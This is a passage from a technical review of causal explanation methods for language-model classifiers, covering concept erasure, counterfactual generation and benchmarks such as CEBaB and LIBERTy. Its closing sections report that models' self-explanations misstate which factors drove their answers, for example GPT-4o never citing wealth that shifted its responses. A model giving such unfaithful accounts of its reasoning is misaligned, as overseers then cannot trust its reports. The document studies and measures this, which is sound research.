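| Treated concept | Balanced | Gentle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.074 | 0.245 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.069 | 0.242 |
| Topic | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.127 |

Feder and colleagues conclude that researchers can use the altered representation to estimate a concept's true effect. They also found that an earlier method, which removes a concept without protecting any control concept, tends to overestimate the effect. But names and pronouns in template sentences are among the easiest concepts to isolate. Feder and colleagues note that a classifier could probably still identify the politician an article is about with the name deleted.

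**Linear erasure** removes a concept without further training. No linear classifier can detect a concept if the average representation is the same for each of the concept's values. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, calculates the smallest change to the representations that makes these averages equal.

The confounding remains, however. Suppose a representation has one number for food and one for service, each 1 if good and 0 if bad. Each number is 1 in half the reviews, and the two are equal in 90% of them. The classifier being explained returns the food number, which averages 0.9 in reviews with good service and 0.1 in reviews with bad service. LEACE makes these averages equal by lowering the food number by 0.4 when service is good and raising it by 0.4 when service is bad. Every prediction therefore changes by 0.4, although the classifier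 ignores service. Fitting LEACE on a sample in which food and service are unrelated would avoid this error.

Erasure also approximates only a review that doesn't reveal how good the service was, not one that praises it. Later layers of a network may still recover the concept non-linearly.

**Counterfactual representations** replace the concept's value instead of erasing it. One method, MiMiC, gives the representations of one group the same average and spread as those of another. In the example, changing bad service to good this way raises the food number by 0.8, the difference between the two group averages. If a classifier is linear in the representation, adding the difference between the group averages changes its output by exactly CONEXP. The resulting score is therefore still correlational, even though the method intervenes on the network.

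### Rerunning a language model with the same randomness

Altering a representation inside a language model also changes what it writes. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, work out what a given text would have been if the altered model had written it. They treat the language model as a structural equation model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and some random noise. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the token it writes is

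argmax [score(token) + noise(token)],

the token with the highest sum. If the noise comes from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, each token appears with its usual probability.

Suppose the scores for "rude" and "friendly" are 1.0 and 0.5, and the noise values are 0.6 and 0.3. The model chooses "rude" because its sum is higher, 1.6 to 0.8. If an intervention changes the scores to 0.2 and 1.2, the same noise leads the model to choose "friendly", 1.5 to 0.8. For an existing text, the noise is unknown, but Ravfogel and colleagues draw noise values that would have produced the text. They first draw a sum for the token that appeared, then draw lower sums for all the other tokens, and subtract the scores to get the noise. The altered model then generates the counterfactual text with this noise.

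The method was used to look for side effects of common interventions. One intervention edited GPT2-XL's stored facts so that the Louvre was in Rome. On 500 continuations of Wikipedia sentences that should have had nothing to do with the museum, this edit and a similar one about koalas changed 10–15% of the text, less than the other interventions tested. Of 75 texts that originally placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% placed it in Rome after the edit and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Unrelated details also changed. In one original text, Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in 1308, but in the counterfactual, Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108.

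These counterfactuals depend on the assumption about noise, which no data can confirm. Suppose a model writes "rude", "slow" or "friendly" with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and an intervention changes these to 20%, 30% and 50%. A program could choose the word by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into segments as long as each word's probability, then drawing a random number. If the segments run in the order rude, slow, friendly, an original "rude" (a number below 0.5) stays "rude" 40% of the time and otherwise becomes "slow". If they run in the order rude, friendly, slow, it still stays "rude" 40% of the time but otherwise becomes "friendly". Both programs give each word the same probability before the intervention and the same probability after it, so the average effect is the same, but the effect on a particular text can differ.

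The method also needs a language model's scores. It suits texts that the model generated, but applying it to a diner's review assumes that people choose words the way the model does.

### Training a proxy for the explained model

A causal proxy model predicts what the explained model would have returned for a counterfactual text, without being given that text. Wu and colleagues train a copy of the explained model to do two things. It should return the same output as the original model for an ordinary review. When the review comes with an instruction such as "service becomes positive", it should return the original model's output for an approximate counterfactual of that review.

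In one version, the instruction is a special token at the end of the review. The other version reserves part of the proxy's internal representation for each concept and copies in the values that the proxy computes for another review with good service. This is an interchange intervention like those used to test causal abstraction, but here it is used for training. Because the copied values are the only sign of the change, the proxy has to store information about service in that part.

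Training the proxy requires counterfactual texts, but using it does not. Wu and colleagues built 19,684 training pairs from human edits and 74,574 by sampling another review with the desired labels. Training the proxy on human edits led to lower errors. With sampled pairs, the proxy learns the average output for reviews with those labels, so a confounder missing from the labels biases it just as it biases matching. With either kind of pair, more training makes the proxy reproduce any systematic error in the pairs more exactly.

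The second version lets researchers check which words affect each reserved part. In one review, a diner complained of loud music and tasteless decorations but praised the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. The part for noise responded most to "loud". The part for service responded to "friendly" and "waiter", but also to "delicious", so it evidently contained some information about the food.

Each model being explained needs its own proxy, which Gat and colleagues consider a major disadvantage. Wu and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by using the proxy in place of the original model. The proxies rated reviews about as well as the original models did, and they explained their own predictions more accurately than they explained the original models' predictions.

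### Building the graph from chains of counterfactuals

The methods described so far take the concepts and their relations as given. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, try to discover them. Their graph also differs from the restaurant graph, in which concepts cause the text and the text causes the prediction. In theirs, the text determines which concepts the language model perceives, and these perceived concepts affect each other and the prediction.

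The method has four phases, and the explained model does most of the work itself:

1. It classifies a set of texts.
2. It proposes concepts that distinguish the predicted classes, and labels each text with the classes that each concept supports.
3. It rewrites each text repeatedly, changing one concept at a time and starting each rewrite from an earlier one.
4. A causal discovery algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of dependence in data, builds a graph from all the rewrites.

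The chains supply combinations of concepts that are rare in ordinary texts. In one example, the model is given "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" and asked to make sensitivity to light point less towards migraine. It might write "I feel a strong headache since this morning". The method keeps a rewrite only if the target concept changes as requested and no more than one or two others change. If a rewrite fails, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts.

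In this example, the rewrite adds when the headache began, and the test won't detect the addition if time of onset isn't on the list of concepts. The test can also reject faithful rewrites because it limits other changes. If one concept affects three others, a faithful rewrite changes all three and fails, so the data would under-represent the strongest dependencies.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested the method on three language models and three tasks: diagnosing diseases, rating film reviews and choosing the better of two answers. No true graph exists for comparison, so they checked whether a concept's direct causes in the graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. The direct causes were better predictors on average in every setting. For diagnosis, the direct causes of the model's output predicted it with 63–67% accuracy, compared with 56–61% for the other sets and 33% for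 guessing.

This is modest evidence that the arrows are causal. Many of the other sets are smaller and would usually predict less well, and a concept that merely correlates with the output can also predict it. The graphs also stopped changing as the chains grew longer, but a stable graph can still be wrong. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the model's errors in labelling and rewriting can carry over into the graph, and that grouping the texts differently might have produced different concepts.

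### When the graph is wrong

All these methods depend on a causal graph or a list of concepts, which may be wrong or incomplete. Gat and colleagues argue that in medicine, drawing a graph is still worth the experts' effort.

Omitting a concept from the causal graph can bias matching without biasing rewriting. The restaurant graph, for example, omits price. Suppose a classifier subtracts 0.5 stars for a complaint about the bill, and that among reviews with the same food, ambiance and noise, 40% of those with good service contain such a complaint, compared with 10% of those with poor service. If this is because expensive restaurants have better waiters, matching understates the effect of service by 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.15 stars, and averaging more matches doesn't remove the error. A rewrite that changes only the description of the service avoids this error because it leaves the complaint in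 place.

But if attentive waiters sell more wine, and some diners then complain about the bill, price is a mediator. Matching correctly includes the extra complaints, while a rewrite that holds the price fixed leaves them out and overstates the total effect by the same 0.15 stars. An analyst who suspects that price matters can run one prompt that holds it fixed and one that lets it change, as in the cough example. If the two estimates differ enough to alter the ranking, the ranking depends on the assumed causal arrow between service and price, which somebody has to justify from knowledge of restaurants.

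## What benchmarks with reference counterfactuals found

Each benchmark supplies reference counterfactuals, and researchers score explanation methods by how closely their estimates match the effects measured with those references. Crowdworkers wrote the references for one benchmark, and GPT-4 wrote them for another. For a third, GPT-4o wrote them from a causal model that the researchers had specified. Asking a language model to rewrite the text was the best method on the first two benchmarks but one of the worst on the third.

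### CEBaB: references edited by people

Abraham and colleagues released CEBaB in 2022, a benchmark built from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite the reviews as if one aspect of the visit had been different, which brought the total to 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the goal of the edit.

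These references contain some error, so even a perfect explanation would not score zero. In 176 cases, two edits started from the same review and had the same goal, and readers' ratings of the two versions usually differed by up to one star. Some edits also removed something unrelated. For example, a worker asked to add a complaint about noise replaced "HOTEL" in "a HOTEL restaurant" with "extremely loud".

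The explained model can respond more strongly than readers do. Changing the service from negative to positive raised readers' ratings by an average of 0.98 stars and BERT's by 1.42.

Abraham and colleagues compared a simple baseline, exact matching on predicted concept labels, with six published methods. One of the six, INLP (iterative nullspace projection), repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect a concept in the network's representation, then removes the direction the classifier used. Another, ConceptSHAP, divides credit among concept directions with Shapley values. The table gives the error distances for BERT predicting one to five stars. Lower distances are better, and the last column is the mean of the other three.

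| Method | Holds other concepts fixed? | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on predicted labels | yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| INLP | no | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| CONEXP | no | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| CausaLM | one of them | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| TCAV | no | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
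| Random explainer | no | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | no | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

S-Learner beat the baseline on L2 distance and INLP narrowly beat it on cosine distance, but no method had a lower mean error than the baseline. Abraham and colleagues call the results "starkly negative". They credit only S-Learner and CausaLM with controlling for confounders, but the baseline also does so, because its matches share the labels of the other concepts. On that reading, the two methods that hold all the other concepts fixed, the baseline and S-Learner, took the first two places. S-Learner's mean error was slightly lower than the baseline's for two of the other networks they tested, GPT-2 and an LSTM.

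The comparison between CONEXP and S-Learner is the most relevant to confounding. Both work from concept labels and the model's outputs, but only S-Learner adjusts for the other concepts. S-Learner had lower errors than CONEXP on all three measures for all four networks, with both the five-class star ratings and the three-class labels.

With only two classes, positive and negative, CONEXP did worse than a method that always reports no effect. For BERT, TCAV had an L2 distance of 0.31, a norm difference of 0.30 and a cosine distance of 1.00, as scores close to zero would produce. CONEXP's L2 distance was 0.51, compared with 0.31 for S-Learner and 0.19 for the matching baseline. CONEXP probably did badly because changing one concept rarely turns a positive review into a negative one, while reviews with good service are positive much more often than reviews with bad service, because the food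 tends to be better too.

Some of the poor results are weaker evidence about faithfulness. TCAV does not take the direction of the change as an input, so it gives the same scores whether the service improves or gets worse. If the tested changes are split equally between the two directions, its average cosine distance must be 1.00, however well it has located the concept. CausaLM and INLP only remove a concept, but the benchmark also includes changes from complaint to praise.

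### Rewriting against matching

In 2023, Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to compare rewriting with several kinds of matching. They explained five models across 24 concept changes, six for each concept. DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the reviews, while two versions of Llama 2 rated them from an instruction alone. The table shows the error distance averaged over the changes, the models and the three measures.

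| Method | One stand-in | Ten stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting with ChatGPT, three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Rewriting with ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, learned causal embedding | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching, general-purpose embeddings (two versions) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
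| Matching, embedding tuned to predict the stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random matching | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The label-matching baseline got almost the same errors for BERT as in Abraham and colleagues' experiment (0.81, 0.58 and 0.45), so that result held up with different candidate reviews.

Propensity matching did worse than chance. Statisticians normally use it to pair cases whose confounders make a treatment equally likely. It probably failed because a classifier estimated the probability of good service from the review itself, which usually says how good the service was. The method then matches a complaint about the waiter with the favourable review to which the classifier gave the lowest probability of good service.

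The embedding tuned to predict the stars probably failed for a different reason. Reviews that are close together in such an embedding tend to have the same number of stars, so the explained model gives the original and its match similar outputs. The estimated effect is then close to zero, with no reliable direction. Consistent with this, the embedding's cosine distances were worse than random matching's for all five models.

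Averaged over many reviews, random matching gives the same result as CONEXP, so comparing it with label matching shows how much is gained by holding the other concepts fixed. With ten stand-ins, label matching lowered the error only from 0.54 to 0.49, whereas rewriting lowered it to between 0.24 and 0.29. Most of rewriting's advantage must therefore come from something other than controlling the three confounders, most likely from keeping the diner's dishes, style and other remarks. Keeping these details matters more for explaining one prediction than for ranking concepts by their average effects, where differences in style can cancel. Gat and colleagues' main results are error distances for single texts, so they don't show how often each method ranked two concepts correctly.

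The learned embedding was the best form of matching, but its training on ChatGPT's counterfactuals contributed little to this result. Gat and colleagues retrained it without generated texts, using only concept labels to tell good matches from bad ones, and its error on the original candidates was almost unchanged. It did equally well when ChatGPT supplied the concept labels instead of people. The generated texts mattered only when the researchers added counterfactuals to the candidates.

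### Tweets with built-in correlations

Because CEBaB was the only benchmark of its kind, Gat and colleagues built another from a collection of tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The models being explained predict whether a tweet supports, opposes or is neutral toward its subject. The counterfactuals change the writer's age (teenage or elderly), gender or job (farmer or professor), each of which can also be unknown.

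The researchers left 30% of the tweets unchanged. For the rest, they picked two of the writer's three traits and had GPT-4 rewrite the tweet to match them. They deliberately chose the traits unevenly, so that certain kinds of writer were correlated with certain opinions. GPT-4 then wrote six reference counterfactuals for each of 500 test tweets, one for every other value of the three traits.

The two explained models learned these correlations to different degrees. A DistilBERT trained on the original opinion labels learned the link between writers and opinions, so the writer's traits affected its predictions. A RoBERTa trained on labels that GPT-4 assigned after the rewriting showed weaker effects. GPT-4 labeled 64.8% of the tweets neutral, compared with 25.5% in the original labels, and this weakened the correlation.

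Matching was harder than on CEBaB because all the candidates were about a different subject from the test tweet. Averaged over both models, the reported error with one stand-in was 0.41 for rewriting with ChatGPT, 0.62 for the learned embedding and 0.70 for random matching. Holding the other labels fixed lowered random matching's error from 0.78 to 0.69 for DistilBERT, which had learned the correlation, but only from 0.62 to 0.61 for RoBERTa. This difference would be expected if confounding distorts a score more when the model responds to the confounders.

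The lead for rewriting should count for less, as Gat and colleagues acknowledge, because a language model also wrote the references. Even so, the rewrites often got the direction of an effect wrong. Their cosine distance was 0.74 for RoBERTa and 0.65 for DistilBERT, compared with about 0.3 on CEBaB. A few stray words in either text can reverse a small effect.

### LIBERTy: references from a specified causal model

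Toker and colleagues released LIBERTy in January 2026. Instead of editing existing text, they wrote a complete causal model for each of three tasks and had GPT-4o turn the model's values into text.

| Task | Text | Label to predict | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | interview between a nurse and a human resources officer | none, verbal, physical | gender, age, race, years in nursing, licence, department, seniority |
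| Disease detection | post on a medical forum | migraine, sinusitis, influenza | seven symptoms, each absent, mild or strong |
| CV screening | personal statement for a job | three levels of quality | gender, race, age, education, social status, experience, volunteering, certificates |

Each concept has an equation that computes it from its causes and a random noise term. In the CV task, the equation for education is

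education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise),

with the result kept between 0 (high school) and 3 (doctorate). The groups are coded as numbers, and the weights only loosely follow employment statistics. Take a Black woman (race 0, gender 0) aged 33 to 44 (age 1) whose noise term is 0.8. The equation gives 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree.

To make the counterfactual, the researchers set gender to 1 and keep the noise at 0.8. Education becomes 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. They then recompute everything that depends on education, such as experience and certificates, so the reference effect is a total effect. GPT-4o writes a new statement from the new values.

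GPT-4o also gets a template and a persona, which stay the same in both versions. The template sets the structure of the text, and the persona supplies details such as hobbies and motivations. For two of the tasks, Gemini derived the templates from real forum posts and personal statements. The researchers also removed all randomness from GPT-4o's word choice, because otherwise it might write a completely different story the second time.

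Thirteen people checked a sample and found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, though only 85% in the CVs. They rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written them in a parallel world.

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen on the generated texts, and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o only an instruction. They compared eight methods: rewriting with Gemini 1.5 Pro, five kinds of matching that each average three matches, the erasure method LEACE, and ConceptSHAP. The comparison doesn't include CONEXP or S-Learner, so it doesn't show how much worse a purely correlational score would do.

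| Method | Error distance | Local order-faithfulness | Global order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, DeBERTa tuned to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching, predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, general sentence embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching, untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
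| Rewriting with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LEACE (disease task, three models) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP (three models) | | | 0.41 |

The local measure, which compares two changes to the same text, counts ties as errors. Many rewrites probably left the prediction unchanged, creating ties, so rewriting's score of 0.49 doesn't mean its orderings were no better than guesses.

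Even the best method got the order wrong in about a quarter of the local comparisons. For one explained model per task, Toker and colleagues also compared each method's top three concepts with the true top three. Every method missed at least one concept on at least one task. The best matcher found all three for DeBERTa on the disease task, but for Qwen on the nurse interviews it left out the department, which had the second-largest effect. For GPT-4o on the CVs, both the best matcher and the rewriting method left out race, which was in the true top three and is the concept that someone auditing the model for discrimination would most want to find.

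### How much the best matcher owes to its resemblance to DeBERTa

The best matcher is itself a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same labels as one of the explained models. The table regroups the results by explained model to show how much this resemblance matters. Each cell gives the error distance, then local order-faithfulness.

| Method | Explaining DeBERTa | Explaining T5 and Qwen | Explaining Llama and GPT-4o |
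|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, DeBERTa tuned to predict the label | 0.16, 0.88 | 0.33, 0.77 | 0.44, 0.64 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.34, 0.78 | 0.42, 0.72 | 0.50, 0.62 |
| Rewriting with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.54, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.38 |

The tuned matcher has the highest order-faithfulness for every model, but its lead over the next-best method shrinks from 0.10 for DeBERTa to 0.05 for the other trained models and 0.02 for the two models not trained on the data. The evidence therefore hardly favours it over simpler matching for large language models prompted with an instruction, which is now a common way to use them.

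It is also unclear why the method works. Toker and colleagues suggest that training the matcher on the task gives it more meaningful neighbourhoods. Yet the equivalent method did no better than random matching on CEBaB, apparently because its neighbours shared a star rating. A matcher tuned to the label can estimate effects well only if its embedding also separates the concepts. That may be easier in LIBERTy, where the texts state most concepts outright, such as a nurse's age and department. Nobody has shown that this explains the method's success there, so it may not work on texts in which people only hint at the concepts.

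### Demographic concepts

Toker and colleagues also use the reference counterfactuals to measure how strongly each explained model responds to a concept, without any explanation method. They sum the absolute changes in the model's class probabilities and average the sums over texts, so 0 means no response and 2 is the maximum. The last row shows how strongly the concept affects the true label in the causal model.

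| | Nurses: race | Nurses: gender | Nurses: age | CVs: race | CVs: gender | CVs: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.35 | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| T5 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Qwen | 0.69 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| True label | 0.48 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.91 |

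Llama and GPT-4o mostly responded less than the trained models did. Toker and colleagues believe that the developers of Llama and GPT-4o reduced the models' sensitivity to demographic traits in the later stages of training. That may be partly true, but the figures don't establish it. On the nurse interviews, GPT-4o responded to race more strongly than any other model did, and more than the causal model would justify. Llama's response on the same task was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, including department and seniority, so it seems to have barely reacted to anything in the interviews, demographic or not. Neither model had seen the training data, so neither could have learned the invented link between a nurse's age and the risk of violence.

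The CV figures are also hard to interpret because, in that causal model, race and gender affect the other concepts only through education. When race changes, education often changes too, and GPT-4o responds strongly to education (0.68). Its 0.42 for race could therefore come entirely from the degrees mentioned in the statements. To learn whether GPT-4o responds to race itself, an auditor would need the direct effect, with education held fixed.

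### Why the order reversed

On CEBaB, the errors from rewriting were little more than half those of the best of the matching methods. On LIBERTy, all five kinds of matching beat rewriting on average. Toker and colleagues attribute this difference to how the benchmarks produce their reference counterfactuals. For CEBaB, crowdworkers made small edits to existing texts, and a language model asked to change one concept does much the same. CEBaB would then favor methods that imitate human editing. LIBERTy produces its references by changing a cause and recomputing its consequences, which a model that edits by rule of thumb can't reproduce.

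The results on CEBaB fit this account, since T5 did best after training on the crowdworkers' own edits. The results on the tweets fit a broader version of it, since GPT-4 wrote the references and ChatGPT's rewrites were the closest. Stand-ins seem to work better when they are made in the same way as the references, whether people or models write them.

By that reasoning, LIBERTy favours matching. GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts that the matching methods choose from, using the same kinds of templates, personas and instructions. Gemini wrote the competing rewrites. Any pattern in GPT-4o's writing that correlates with a concept will appear in both the references and the matches, but not necessarily in Gemini's rewrites.

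One of the printed examples shows how this could happen. In a marketing specialist's personal statement, the only concept changed is her social status, from low to medium. GPT-4o's new version also credits her with raising client engagement and leading teams, neither of which was in the original. These additions don't follow from the causal model. They may well affect a CV-screening model's output, and the reference effect of social status would include that effect. If GPT-4o regularly gives people of higher status more achievements, estimates from matching will reflect this pattern, but those from a careful edit won't. If the additions are accidental, they increase every method's error.

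Toker and colleagues count GPT-4o as part of the data-generating process, so the reference is exact by their definition. They point out that language models write a growing share of real text. The definition works if an employer's applicants have GPT-4o write their statements from a list of facts. But if applicants write their own, the reference effect is the wrong target because it includes the way GPT-4o writes, and the method that comes closest to it isn't necessarily the most faithful.

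The results fit poorly with another part of the explanation, that an editor doesn't know how one concept changes another. If this were the main problem, rewriting should have the lowest error where concepts rarely affect each other. But its error was highest (0.67) in the disease task, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom, and lowest (0.47) on the nurse interviews, where most concepts affect others. The forum posts are about 300 words long and may mention a symptom in several places, so some edits may have left traces of the old value. That would also explain why so many rewrites seem not to have changed the prediction.

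The choice of prompt made little difference. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the CVs and describe the one that names the mediators and confounders as the best, but in their table the one that lists all the other concepts scored best. It had an error of 0.54 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the prompt they used throughout. The best matcher scored 0.28 and 0.79 on the same models and texts, so switching prompts would not have closed the gap. Rewriting had the lowest error of any method in one case, GPT-4o on the CVs, at 0.43.

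The benchmarks differ in other ways that could matter, including text length, the models that did the rewriting and the models being explained. A study could isolate the effect of the references by having people edit LIBERTy's texts and scoring the same methods against both sets. Having a model other than GPT-4o write the candidates for matching would show how much matching depends on a shared author.

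LIBERTy also does not test matching's main weakness, which is bias from concepts missing from the list. With real reviews, the list may be incomplete. LIBERTy's texts depend only on the listed concepts, the template and the persona, and the researchers drew the template and persona at random. No unlisted concept, such as price, can therefore be a common cause of the treated concept and the text. The concept labels are also reliable, since the classifiers that predict them were right 90% to 96% of the time. The two matchers that use these labels came second and third, even though they hold mediators fixed and so aim to estimate the direct effect, while the reference is the total effect.

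## Whether language models rank their own reasons correctly

If someone asks a language model which factors decided its answer, it names a few in order of importance, which gives a ranking in words. To test the ranking, researchers change each factor, measure how often the answer changes, and compare the measured order with the stated one.

Suppose a model recommends a financial adviser to a client and says that the client's goals mattered most, then age, then assets. Researchers change one fact at a time and ask again three times (the numbers are invented):

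| Fact about the client | Stated rank | Answer changed in |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 2 of 3 trials |
| Age | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Assets | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Occupation | not cited | 1 of 3 |

The three facts the model cited were, from largest to smallest measured effect, assets, goals and age. This order has a rank correlation of −0.5 with the order the model stated. The model also chose the wrong facts, because it left out occupation, which had more effect than age.

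### The September 2026 test

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, used two tasks:

- **Recommending an adviser.** The model reads one of 100 synthetic client profiles, each with 18 facts, and picks one of 13 advisers.
- **Judging risk.** The model reads one of 100 synthetic prompts and rates its risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combines an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to get round a model's safety rules.

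In both tasks, the model also names its top three factors, in order, from a fixed list. The eight models tested are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 counted four times, once at each level of reasoning effort, so GPT-5.4 accounts for half the weight in every average.

The researchers changed each factor in three trials, and its necessity score is the share of those trials in which the answer changed. They replaced a client fact with the most different valid value, such as the opposite end of the income scale, and they deleted a risky passage from a prompt. A factor's sufficiency score is the share of trials in which the answer stayed the same when they kept that factor and hid the other client facts or deleted the other risky passages.

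| | Adviser: necessity | Adviser: sufficiency | Risk: necessity | Risk: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited three were the strongest (ties allowed) | 42% | 42% | 74% | 91% |
| Mean rank correlation with stated order | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Lowest and highest model | 0.15, 0.57 | 0.17, 0.52 | 0.01, 0.71 | 0.35, 0.76 |

The risk task is easier because a prompt contains at most four risks. If a prompt contains three and the model cites all of them, the model can't have missed a stronger one.

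For clients, 42% is far better than guessing would achieve without ties, since there are 816 ways to choose three facts from 18. But scores based on three trials often tie, which makes guessing more likely to succeed, so it is hard to say how much better 42% is. Noise tends to lower the percentage, because the test compares the highest of 15 uncited scores with the lowest of three cited ones. If all 18 facts were equally important and each trial were a coin toss, an uncited fact would score higher than the lowest-scoring cited one 98% of the time. The real distortion is probably much smaller, because the researchers used the setting that makes a model's answers least random.

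An explanation can omit a stronger fact without being much worse. The three cited client facts had a mean necessity of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for the three strongest uncited ones. The comparison favored the uncited facts, because the researchers selected them for their high scores.

The low correlations for order have several causes besides poor self-knowledge. The prompt told models to consider both necessity and sufficiency but asked for one ranking, and for clients the two criteria correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35. In preliminary tests of the same answer format, about a quarter of the ranking positions changed when the researchers repeated a question. The averages also leave out responses in which all three cited factors had the same score.

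Models did much better at identifying what matters in general. Across the 18 client facts, a fact's citation rate correlated at 0.90 with its average necessity and at 0.81 with its average sufficiency. A model can therefore be right that assets usually matter but wrong about whether they decided a particular recommendation. For the eight kinds of risk, the correlations were lower, at 0.69 and 0.50. Models cited attempts to get round safety rules most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the risk score more.

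### Choosing factors and ordering them

Pawar and colleagues conclude that choosing the right factors and ranking them correctly are separate abilities. For the invented client, a model that cited assets, goals and age would rank them correctly but miss occupation, while one that cited occupation, goals and assets would choose the three strongest factors but reverse their order.

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 differed in this way on the adviser task. Opus missed a more necessary fact in 51% of responses and Sonnet in 64%. But Sonnet's stated order correlated at 0.45 with the average of the two scores, compared with 0.18 for Opus. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose sufficient facts, without steadily improving their order:

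| GPT-5.4 reasoning effort | Missed a more sufficient client fact | Order: necessity | Order: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Low | 60% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 48% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| High | 40% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Some of this separation may come from the measure, because the correlation covers only the facts a model cites. A model that cites three strong facts may have to order three nearly equal effects, which is harder than ordering one strong effect and two weak ones. Giving every model the same three facts to rank would remove this difference in difficulty.

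### Effects that explanations leave out

*Walk the Talk?* scores faithfulness by correlating each concept's measured effect on a model's answers with the share of explanations that cite the concept. GPT-4o rewrote each question to change or remove one concept at a time, and the concept's effect is how much the model's answer probabilities shifted. The researchers collected 50 responses to each version of 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical exams.

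One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks who is "generally incompetent". These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Concept | Measured effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", and its explanations cited the question's ambiguity. When the rewrite left out the men's wealth, the question was at least as ambiguous, but GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth evidently made it more likely to answer "undetermined", and its explanations never mentioned this effect. GPT-4o's score on this question was −0.34.

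A model can score high despite a similar omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, even though only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28. The correlation stayed high because the model also relied on what the men were doing and always cited it.

Across the social-bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The uncertainty is large because each task had only 30 questions. On social bias, the 90% interval is 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

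### Correlating influence with mention

In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) used a simpler test to check whether explanations mention inserted words when they matter. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and recorded whether the inserted word changed the answer (influence) and whether the explanation contained it (mention). Their measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between these two yes-or-no variables.

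Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 15 of these 20 and 20 of the other 80. Phi-CCT is then

(15 × 60 − 20 × 5) / √(35 × 65 × 20 × 80) = 0.42.

An earlier test checked only whether a model mentioned the influential words, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. A model gets no credit for this under Phi-CCT, because it would mention every word whether or not the word mattered.

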